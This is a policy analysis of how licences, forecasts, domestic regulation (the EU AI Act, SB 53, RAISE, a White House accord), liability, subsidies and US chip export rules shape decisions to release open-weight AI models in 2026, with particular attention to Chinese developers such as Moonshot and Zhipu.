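Many of the strongest open models of 2026 came with restrictions, and Brand and Lambert noticed licences becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". Zhipu published the weights of GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 without restrictions on use, according to Epoch's data, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before selling access to the model. Moonshot also restricts large hosts, but asks them for money instead.

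The rule that companies restrict their models if they depend on them for income, and license them more permissively if they have other income, is right for four of eight companies, which is no better than chance. It holds for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend on their models and restrict the best ones, and for Meituan, a delivery company that published LongCat-2.5 under the MIT licence. It fails for DeepSeek and Reflection, which depend on their models but use permissive licences, and for Alibaba and Meta, which have other income but restrict their large models.

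### How past forecasts turned out

The table compares forecasts about open models with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" (Yang Zhilin, Moonshot) | March 2024 | Moonshot released K3 in 2026 |
| Meta will not open all its strongest models (Bellan) | July 2025 | Correct |
| Meta will return to open models (Axios) | April 2026 | Correct, four months later |
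| Chinese developers will mostly open smaller or weaker models (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | Wrong by July |
| Closed American developers will clearly draw ahead (Lambert) | May 2026 | Not on general indexes, still ahead in hacking |
| Chinese open developers will have funding trouble, perhaps from late 2026 (Lambert) | May 2026 | Little sign so far |
| The US will start to regain ground in the use of open models (Lambert) | May 2026 | Not due until early 2027 |
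| Chinese developers will charge for hosting (Goldman Sachs) | July 2026 | Correct for Moonshot |

The least accurate predictions came from people who expected cost to keep strong models closed. Yang was wrong even about his own company, and ChinaTalk inferred from Chinese developers' shortage of money that they would close their best models. LongCat-2.5 has 1.6 trillion weights and K3 has more, so neither was cheap to train.

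ChinaTalk doubted that even a spectacular DeepSeek model would change the economics for DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. That view is still largely untested, because V4, released in April, was good but not spectacular by CAISI's measure. Zhipu and Moonshot released stronger open models within three months, but possibly for reasons unrelated to V4.

The two correct forecasts about Meta were based instead on information about the company's plans. Bellan relied on Zuckerberg's letter, and Axios reported what Meta intended to do. Reporters can give useful warning by learning of a decision after a company has made it, but their success is little evidence about whether anyone can predict the decision from a company's finances or test scores.

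Lambert's prediction about funding looks doubtful at the moment. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. Moonshot's valuation also rose sharply over the summer. Lambert expected any funding trouble to show up in the models three to nine months later, so if it began in December 2026, the effect would appear between March and September 2027.

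Lambert also predicted that people would keep calling for bans on certain open models, but that no country could enforce one because developers elsewhere would release similar models. The restriction on DeepSeek does not test this prediction, because it applies to government purchases and everyone else can still download the weights.

Some forecasts fail because they rely on outdated estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. When the Chinese model K3 came out, American AI leaders and policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, but British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking. The estimates were therefore further off for coding than for hacking.

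### Notice between announcement and release

Many developers now sell access to a model before they publish its weights, so outsiders know shortly before the release what is coming.

| Model | Developer announced release or launched model | Weights published | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 27 July | 10 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 August | 15 October | 66 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days |
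| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | by 5 November | 12 or 13 days |
| LongCat-2.5 | early November | by 15 November | 7 days |

Moonshot AI put a countdown to 27 July on its download page for K3, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that it published the weights that day. It promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. Alibaba was vaguer about Qwen3.8-Max. In late July it promised to publish the weights "soon", in the words of Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and was no more specific until 3 August.

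Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two extra weeks of safety tests because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick reports that an announced release date passed in the meantime, although the 14 days match the delay Zhipu described. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

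Ten days is enough for a quick test. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of K3's hacking ability came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But the agencies could run only a small selection of tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

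The table includes only models that developers went on to release, so it cannot show how often they break such promises. Developers also release some models with less warning. Zhipu let people try GLM-5.3-Flash under another name for six days before releasing it, so most users did not know whose model it was. Nvidia, by contrast, gave at least a month's notice of Nemotron 4 Super.

### Which indicators help

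A simple baseline forecast is that each company will keep the weights of its next strong model open or closed, as it did with its last one. This would have been right for DeepSeek V4, MiniMax M3, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would have been wrong for Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed, and for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba opened after keeping its spring models closed. Five out of seven is fair for such a simple rule, but it can never predict a change of policy. Other indicators are useful only if they improve on its forecasts.

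| Indicator | What it might help to predict | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best open model | Whether a company releases | Yes, in Habibi's regression, on data from before most of the strong Chinese releases |
| Lead over the best closed model | Whether a company releases | No |
| A published release date | When | Only informally, on a handful of promises |
| Traces in public code | When | No, only isolated examples |
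| Funding | Whether a company can train its next model | No |
| Licence changes | The next licence, possibly a retreat from openness | No |
| Chip supply | When, and how many companies can compete | No |
| Draft laws and export rules | Whether many developers stop together | No |

References to a new model in public code can give a few days' more warning than the official announcement. References to Kimi K3.1 had appeared in public software libraries by 20 October, three days before the launch and about two weeks before the weights were released. Software that runs models has to be changed to support a new one, so a developer that wants hosts to be ready on the first day will find it hard to avoid leaving such traces. They show that a model is coming, but not necessarily that its weights will be public.

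**Funding** is harder to interpret. A company that runs out of money cannot train another strong model, but one that is merely short of money may release a model's weights to attract customers and investors, as Moonshot did while raising capital. Funding is therefore probably a better predictor of how good the next model will be than of whether its weights will be public.

A stricter licence may mean that a developer is preparing to close its models, or that it is charging large hosts so that it can keep publishing them. MiniMax banned free commercial use of M2.7 in the spring but went on to release M3. The licence terms of the next two or three flagship models from Moonshot and MiniMax should show which explanation is better.

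Chip supply probably affects timing most. A shortage delays training, which lengthens the lag, but it also makes a developer more willing to let other companies host the finished model. Meituan's use of Chinese hardware makes access to Nvidia chips a less reliable indicator than it was a year earlier.

A forecaster could test these indicators by writing down a probability for each expected release before the developer announces anything, then scoring each forecast by the square of its error. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the release happens and 0.81 if it does not. Over a few dozen releases, the scores would show whether forecasts based on funding or chips are more accurate than forecasts that assume companies will repeat their past behavior. Lambert's bets cannot be scored this way because they don't include probabilities.

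## Which domestic rules and subsidies change the decision to release?

A government can change what a developer gains or gives up by publishing a model's weights. It can make closed models more expensive to sell, make open models more expensive to release, or pay part of the training costs. Bans, chip controls and limits on buying foreign models mainly affect developers abroad. Most of the domestic measures are small compared with the fees a frontier model can earn, so they matter more for weaker models.

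### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. Developers of open source models are exempt from these three duties, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

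The exemption makes it slightly cheaper to release a model than to sell access to it. It should matter most to small developers, for whom paperwork is a larger share of costs. But many open weight models do not qualify. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not monetize it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence fails the test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies above a certain number of users to get another licence. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users is such a restriction, and the revenue thresholds for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 are similar enough that both would probably fail too.

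The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as monetized if some users get it free while others pay, or if people cannot use it without buying support, but they allow optional paid services. Alibaba can therefore publish a small Qwen model under Apache, sell hosting for it and keep the exemption. Moonshot cannot keep the exemption while it charges large hosts for K3. The rule favours companies that already earn money from a complementary product or service over those that need licence income to pay for training.

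The limit for systemic risk matters more for safety. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that figure is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would cross the limit at about 40 trillion training tokens. A model like Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, would cross it at about 56 trillion.

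A model above the limit loses the exemption whatever its licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. The exemption therefore cannot encourage the release of the strongest models. The safety duties may discourage it, because a developer that publishes weights has to deal with risks from copies it cannot monitor or correct.

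The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the exemption differently. No study has measured whether the exemption or its limit has changed any release.

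### How a legal definition of openness could change a release

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a law of this type as a game between two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other customizes it for a particular use. The law sets a threshold of openness, θ, and any developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty, p. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of complying with duties from which open models are exempt.

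The two companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses its openness, ω, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and the customizer decides how much to improve the model. If the model's performance starts at a, the customizer raises it to

A = a + ω × (1 − δ × (1 − ω) − c × ω) ÷ 2

where δ is the developer's agreed share of revenue and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. Revenue equals A. The developer's profit is

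(e × ω + δ × (1 − ω)) × A − a × ω − c × A × (1 − ω) − p

where e is the benefit to its reputation and p applies only if ω is below θ. Opening the model shrinks the share the developer can collect, because it can no longer charge for everything, but encourages the customizer to do more work.

In one example, Qiu and colleagues consider a weak model (a = 0.1), with c at 0.05 and e at 0.1. They compare the outcome without a law to the outcome with a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05.

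| | No law | Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (ω) | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's agreed share (δ) | 53% | 97% |
| Performance after customization (A) | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's profit | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Customizer's profit | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Under the law, the developer's 97% share applies only to the 40% of the model that is still closed, so it gets about 39% of revenue. Reputation is worth another 6%. Together these come to 0.123. Documenting and releasing the model costs 0.060 and running it costs 0.005, so the developer keeps 0.058.

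Both companies gain, but they would not reach this outcome without the law. If the customizer agreed to a 97% share and there were no penalty, the developer would do best to keep the model closed. It would earn about 0.092 and the customizer would get almost nothing, so the customizer refuses. With the penalty, the developer would earn only 0.042 by staying closed, which is less than it earns by opening, so the customizer can believe its promise to open the model.

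With that division of revenue, any penalty above about 0.034 is enough. The paper's general formula puts the break-even penalty at 0.195 because it assumes that the model performs equally well after customization whether it is open or closed, but in this example openness nearly triples the final performance. A regulator who relied on the formula could set the penalty more than five times too high.

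The result changes for a strong model. If a were 1 and the other numbers stayed the same, a developer that met the 0.6 threshold would lose money no matter how the companies divided the revenue. A moderate penalty would then only take money from a closed developer, and a very large one would drive the model off the market. Qiu and colleagues conclude that openness rules can benefit both companies when models are weak, but at best move money from developers to customizers when models are strong.

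That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the cost of opening a model, a × ω, rises in proportion to its performance. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rising cost to documentation and safety work, but a developer that does little of either can publish a strong model's weights very cheaply. The game also has only one developer and leaves out harm to the public. The paper's evidence from real models is that better models tend to be more closed, but its data class Gemma 2 and two Qwen models as closed although their developers published the weights. It has no data on how developers responded to a law. Xu and colleagues showed with a different model that mandates and subsidies can also backfire by changing the fees developers charge.

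### Disclosure duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it has no exemption for open weights. The statute counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. Developers must publish a report on a model by the time they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a general safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

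These duties cost about the same whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights, and none of them requires it to wait for approval. They should therefore have little effect on a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. Two details do bear on open weights:

- The framework must cover how the company protects *unreleased* weights from theft, so the legislature evidently expected that some developers would release theirs.
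- A developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. Under this definition, Meta could not dismiss a danger by pointing out that Kimi K3 already gives the same answers.

The second detail makes SB 53 stricter than the marginal risk test that supporters of open weights prefer. But it affects only what a developer must assess and disclose, because the law does not forbid a release that turns out to be dangerous.

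SB 53 may also miss many strong open models. By the same rule of thumb, a model that uses 42 billion weights per token would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ calculations, far more than developers usually report. Some models could still reach that threshold because later training counts towards the total. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so it would exempt a fast-growing company like Moonshot from the heavier duties for a time.

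New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have restricted open releases more than closed ones, because a developer cannot correct an open model after release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A developer that cannot see how people use its weights will learn of fewer incidents, and so will report fewer.

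No study has measured the effect of SB 53 on releases, and nobody can yet measure the effect of RAISE.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is two pages long. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

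- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord's controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it has no separate controls for open weights. The controls are much less effective once the weights are public, because an auditor can then check only how the developer tested the model before release.

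The signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every date and still publish a model's weights before its auditor had reported.

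Adding controls is a small burden for the six companies that signed the White House accord, since all of them already had several of the practices in place, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord leaves out most of the strongest open weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, could be the first large open release from a signatory after the January deadline. If Nvidia publishes the auditor's findings before it releases the weights, the accord will have changed how the company releases models.

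A separate federal framework for testing models before release treats open and closed models differently. Trump ordered it on 3 June, and the administration completed it in August. Developers can voluntarily hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Reports collected by Fortune (2026) suggest that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending it to open models (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

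A developer that accepts a 30-day review loses a month of sales while its model is newest. Some critics told Fortune that if only closed developers accept that delay, their open competitors gain a month on them. The effect is probably small, because the review is optional and many open developers already sell access for a week or more before they publish weights. For safety, the policy exempts the wrong models, because testing before release is most valuable for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

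### Liability for harm from released weights

A developer can also decide against a release because it fears lawsuits. The expected cost is

expected damages = chance of serious harm × chance that a court holds the developer liable × amount it would pay

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contributes to a $5 billion disaster, and a 20% chance that a court would then make the developer pay. The expected damages are $1 million. A company that earns $50 million in profit from selling access to the model will accept that risk, but one that expects the release to bring in $500,000 of extra business elsewhere will not. The developer of a closed model can also raise its price, buy insurance or fix the fault once someone reports it, whereas a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. Small expected damages could therefore have a large effect on releases that earn little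 or nothing directly.

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A startup with $20 million would lose everything in such a case, but its expected damages are only $4,000. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes this weakness of liability law. Liability is therefore likely to deter Google or Microsoft from publishing small models more than it deters a young company from publishing a very strong one, which is nearly the opposite of what would be best for safety.

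Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases when the facts show that the developer risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Developers would then have to take the larger risk into account while they could still pay. But courts could award these damages only after a smaller accident had happened and someone had traced it to the model.

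Tracing harm to its source is especially hard with open weights. Suppose one person removes a model's safeguards, another hosts the altered copy and a third uses it to attack a hospital's computers. A court would have to decide whether the original developer had been careless, whether the attack would have happened anyway with a different model (the question of marginal risk), and whether the later changes and the crime relieve the developer of responsibility. A developer that could easily have foreseen the removal of its safeguards has a weaker defence. The records that might settle these questions are often on the attacker's machine, if they exist at all. The disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences are little help to the developer, because they do not bind a hospital that never accepted them.

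The EU's AI Act moves some regulatory duties to whoever modifies a model, but only if the modification is large enough. CADE notes that a company that alters a model may count as its provider if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing safeguards, the most dangerous modification, takes far less computing than that, so the person who does it falls outside the rule.

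A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they were not careless. It exempts free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model should be exempt. Alibaba and Nvidia publish models to sell something else, so courts may have to decide whether their releases are commercial. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market can become liable as its manufacturer. No study has measured how the prospect of liability affects decisions to release weights.

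### Public money and the conditions on it

Governments have a good reason to pay for open models, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes this case by comparing open models to open source software, which the American military and federal research agencies rely on. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supports open source AI and recommends giving startups and academics better access to computing (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*).

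American spending has been modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much university research, and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with $75 million coming from the government. The total is less than the roughly $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for training one frontier open weight model. The same month, Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called for at least one laboratory with more than 10,000 of the newest chips. SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the legislature has to fund it separately.

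European governments have mostly offered time on public supercomputers. In 2024 four companies each won €250,000 and two million hours of computing in an EU competition. Switzerland's public universities trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on a national supercomputer. They released it under the Apache license in September 2025, along with its training methods. Such models are useful for research and for languages that large companies neglect, but they are well behind the most capable models.

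Money for training affects whether a model exists, but under Lerner and Tirole's conditions it doesn't necessarily change whether the developer releases it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer with a strong model could earn 200 in fees or gain 30 from a release, so a government would have to offer it more than 170 to release the model. A developer that could earn only 20 in fees would release its model anyway, so paying it to do so would achieve nothing. Subsidies for release are therefore expensive in the cases where they would work. A government that wants a strong open model would do better to pay for training in advance and make release part of the contract.

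Funders already attach conditions. The winners of the EU competition had to publish either their research or their models, under a non-commercial licence that would not qualify for the AI Act's exemption. A funder could also require a developer to let CAISI or UK AISI test a model for 30 days before releasing the weights, or to sell access for two months first so that problems have time to appear. A developer will accept such terms if the grant is worth more to it than the delay costs. A funder that provides a public supercomputer has extra leverage, because it can see how much computing a project uses and can stop a run.

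If a grant's final payment depends on publishing the weights, the developer has a reason to publish even after a worrying test. The funder should instead pay once the tests are complete and let the developer keep the money if both agree to withhold the model. Conditions also apply only to developers who take the grant. Meta and Alibaba don't need public money, and the models that do depend on it are mostly too weak to pose much marginal risk. Conditions on testing would matter far more if a government paid for a project as large as Lambert's.

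No study has measured how any of these instruments affects actual releases, so the last column of the table describes other support for the likely response.

| Instrument | Cost or benefit it changes | Likely response | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption | Lowers the paperwork for qualifying open models | Small developers release slightly more, under permissive licences | Weak: Qiu and colleagues' theory |
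| EU duties for systemic risk | Raise the cost of releasing the largest models | A few large models stay closed or come out later | Very weak: reasoning from the rules |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Add similar disclosure costs to open and closed models | Little change in releases, more published risk assessments | Moderate on the duties, none on the response |
| White House accord | Adds audits and board review for six companies | Little change unless audits finish before release | Weak: voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December |
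| Federal testing framework | Delays closed models by up to 30 days | A slight advantage for open developers | Very weak: press reports of an unpublished text |
| Liability | Raises the expected cost of release, mostly for rich companies | Large companies withhold models that earn them little | Weak: legal and economic theory |
| Grants and public computing | Pay for training | More open models, mostly behind the frontier | Moderate: several publicly funded models exist |
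| Conditions on grants | Trade money for testing or delay | Recipients comply if the grant is large enough | Weak: past conditions concerned openness, not safety |

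## Can one country influence what developers in another release?

Most of the strongest open weight models come from Chinese companies, and American and European rules for developers barely apply to them. The United States can still put pressure on these companies because they train on American chips, learn from American closed models and rely on American firms to host their models for many foreign customers. In 2026 the US government tried or considered measures in all three areas, and the Chinese government began to discuss restrictions of its own.

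### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials tried to restrict Chinese open models before Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes several attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these plans.

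K3 revived the idea, and by then some of the earlier opponents had left the White House. Axios reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and breaking American export rules. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Moonshot denies the distillation. It has not disclosed which chips it used, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*.

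The accusation about chips is plausible but unproven. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that they heard at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories still trained their best models largely on chips of the GB300's generation, which they accessed through partners abroad. That fits Kratsios's account, but it doesn't show what Moonshot did. It was also unclear whether using chips in Thailand remotely was illegal at the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the government's later claims about the legal status of such arrangements contestable.

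David Sacks, an investor and outside adviser to the White House, had already written on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source may have taken sides in the dispute, but closed laboratories would clearly profit from such a ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to anyone who runs a model, argued for embracing Chinese AI. The industry letter in support of open weights followed on 24 July.

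Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as promised, and no general ban followed. Amazon was hosting K3 by October. The government took narrower steps, such as restricting DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). One of Axios's sources had predicted in July that procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure would serve the same purpose as a ban.

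The threat of a ban did not stop the release. This is only weak evidence about threats in general, because Moonshot had already promised the weights and would have lost face by withdrawing them. Later releases are better evidence. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, when both companies knew Washington's position.

### What a ban can reach

A government can stop companies in its territory from hosting a model and refuse to buy products that contain it. It cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, or stop a host in another country from serving the model. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

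A government order can lead to a closed model being switched off worldwide, which could not happen with K3. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

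| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Effect on a Chinese developer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hosting | American cloud and hosting companies | Hosts abroad, companies that run their own copies | Ends payments from American hosts |
| Procurement bar | Agencies and their contractors | All other users | Small |
| Ban on business use | Large companies that regulators can inspect | Users abroad, renamed copies inside other products | Small now, because many users pay the developer nothing |
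| Entity List | American suppliers of the developer | People who download the weights | None directly, but chips become harder to buy |

The Entity List does little to restrict American access to a listed laboratory's weights. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Amazon hosts its GLM-5.3, although Axios's source expected a listing to cut off American access to a laboratory's models unless the government granted a licence.

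A hosting ban would hurt Moonshot, which has asked the large American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. But it would give Moonshot little reason to keep its weights private, because the ban would reduce its income whether or not it published them. American businesses that could no longer use a Chinese model on an American host would be unlikely to send their data to China instead. Closing the model would pay only if Chinese customers made up for the lost American revenue, and Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China.

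How much a ban would help safety depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Keeping Chinese models out of American hospitals and power companies reduces the risk from any hidden faults or biases in them. But a ban on American business use does almost nothing to stop criminals from using the models. For example, American procurement rules could not have prevented the break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, which were reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

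### The House chairmen's proposals

The South Korean case comes from a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees had spent seven months studying why American companies adopt Chinese models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

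The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse in one way, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The comparison is weaker on replacement, because a telephone company must send people to its towers to remove equipment, whereas the chairmen estimate that a software company can replace one model with another in months.

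According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen make 12 recommendations, which include:

- an American open weight initiative
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The bill of materials addresses renamed copies. It would also make the other measures easier to enforce, since an agency cannot exclude a model it does not know it is using. But it relies on suppliers to declare honestly, and they may not know which models their own suppliers have used.

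These proposals could change which models American companies use, but they would hardly affect which models Chinese companies release. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the chairmen's investigation. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no income if Airbnb switched to an American model.

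### Cutting off computing abroad

Chip controls affect developers more directly, because they limit what a company can train. For years, Chinese companies could avoid much of the controls' effect by renting American chips in other countries. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China called this dependence on foreign cloud computing a weakness that the United States had not fully exploited.

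A new Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company that has its headquarters in China or a Chinese ultimate parent. The rule therefore also applies when the data centre's customer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

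The rule measures computing by total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A laboratory needs far more than that to train a model near the frontier. The ATOM Project's proposal for one competitive American laboratory called for more than 10,000 of the newest chips.

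Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because people might divert the chips.

The same rule removes an export classification that the Biden administration created for AI model weights in January 2025. That classification never covered published weights, so its removal doesn't affect open releases. But the removal suggests that Washington currently prefers to control chips.

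### Slower training and stronger reasons to release

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both delays are forecasts, and the government could still grant licences to some data centres.

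The same shortage gives a developer more reason to publish the models it does finish, because it can serve fewer customers itself. In a hypothetical example, customers want 100 units of a model's output. The developer earns $1 on each unit it serves and $0.30 on each unit a licensed host serves. If it publishes the weights, it serves 40 units and hosts serve the other 60.

| Units the developer can serve | Profit if closed | Profit if released |
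|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $58 |
| 40 | $40 | $58 |

A developer earns more by releasing its model's weights if it has too few chips and cannot raise its price enough to compensate. Otherwise, it earns more by keeping them closed.

Chinese chips may not solve this problem soon. Graylin and colleagues describe a Huawei system that links 8,192 chips to make up for each chip's weakness. The design speeds up training but does much less to lower the cost of each token served. A company that moved to Chinese hardware might therefore be able to train its next model but still want other firms to host it.

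The rule does not seem to stop those firms, because an American host that runs K3 uses its chips to serve its own customers, not Moonshot. But the rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and lawyers may ask whether a host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue is partly providing computing for Moonshot.

On balance the rule should reduce the supply of strong open models, because slower training is likely to matter more than the stronger motive to publish. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek already publish most of their best models, so if Moonshot's major releases fall from two a year to one, it cannot make up the loss by becoming more willing to publish. The stronger motive matters more for a company that might or might not publish, such as Alibaba, which kept its spring models closed and released a stronger one openly in August.

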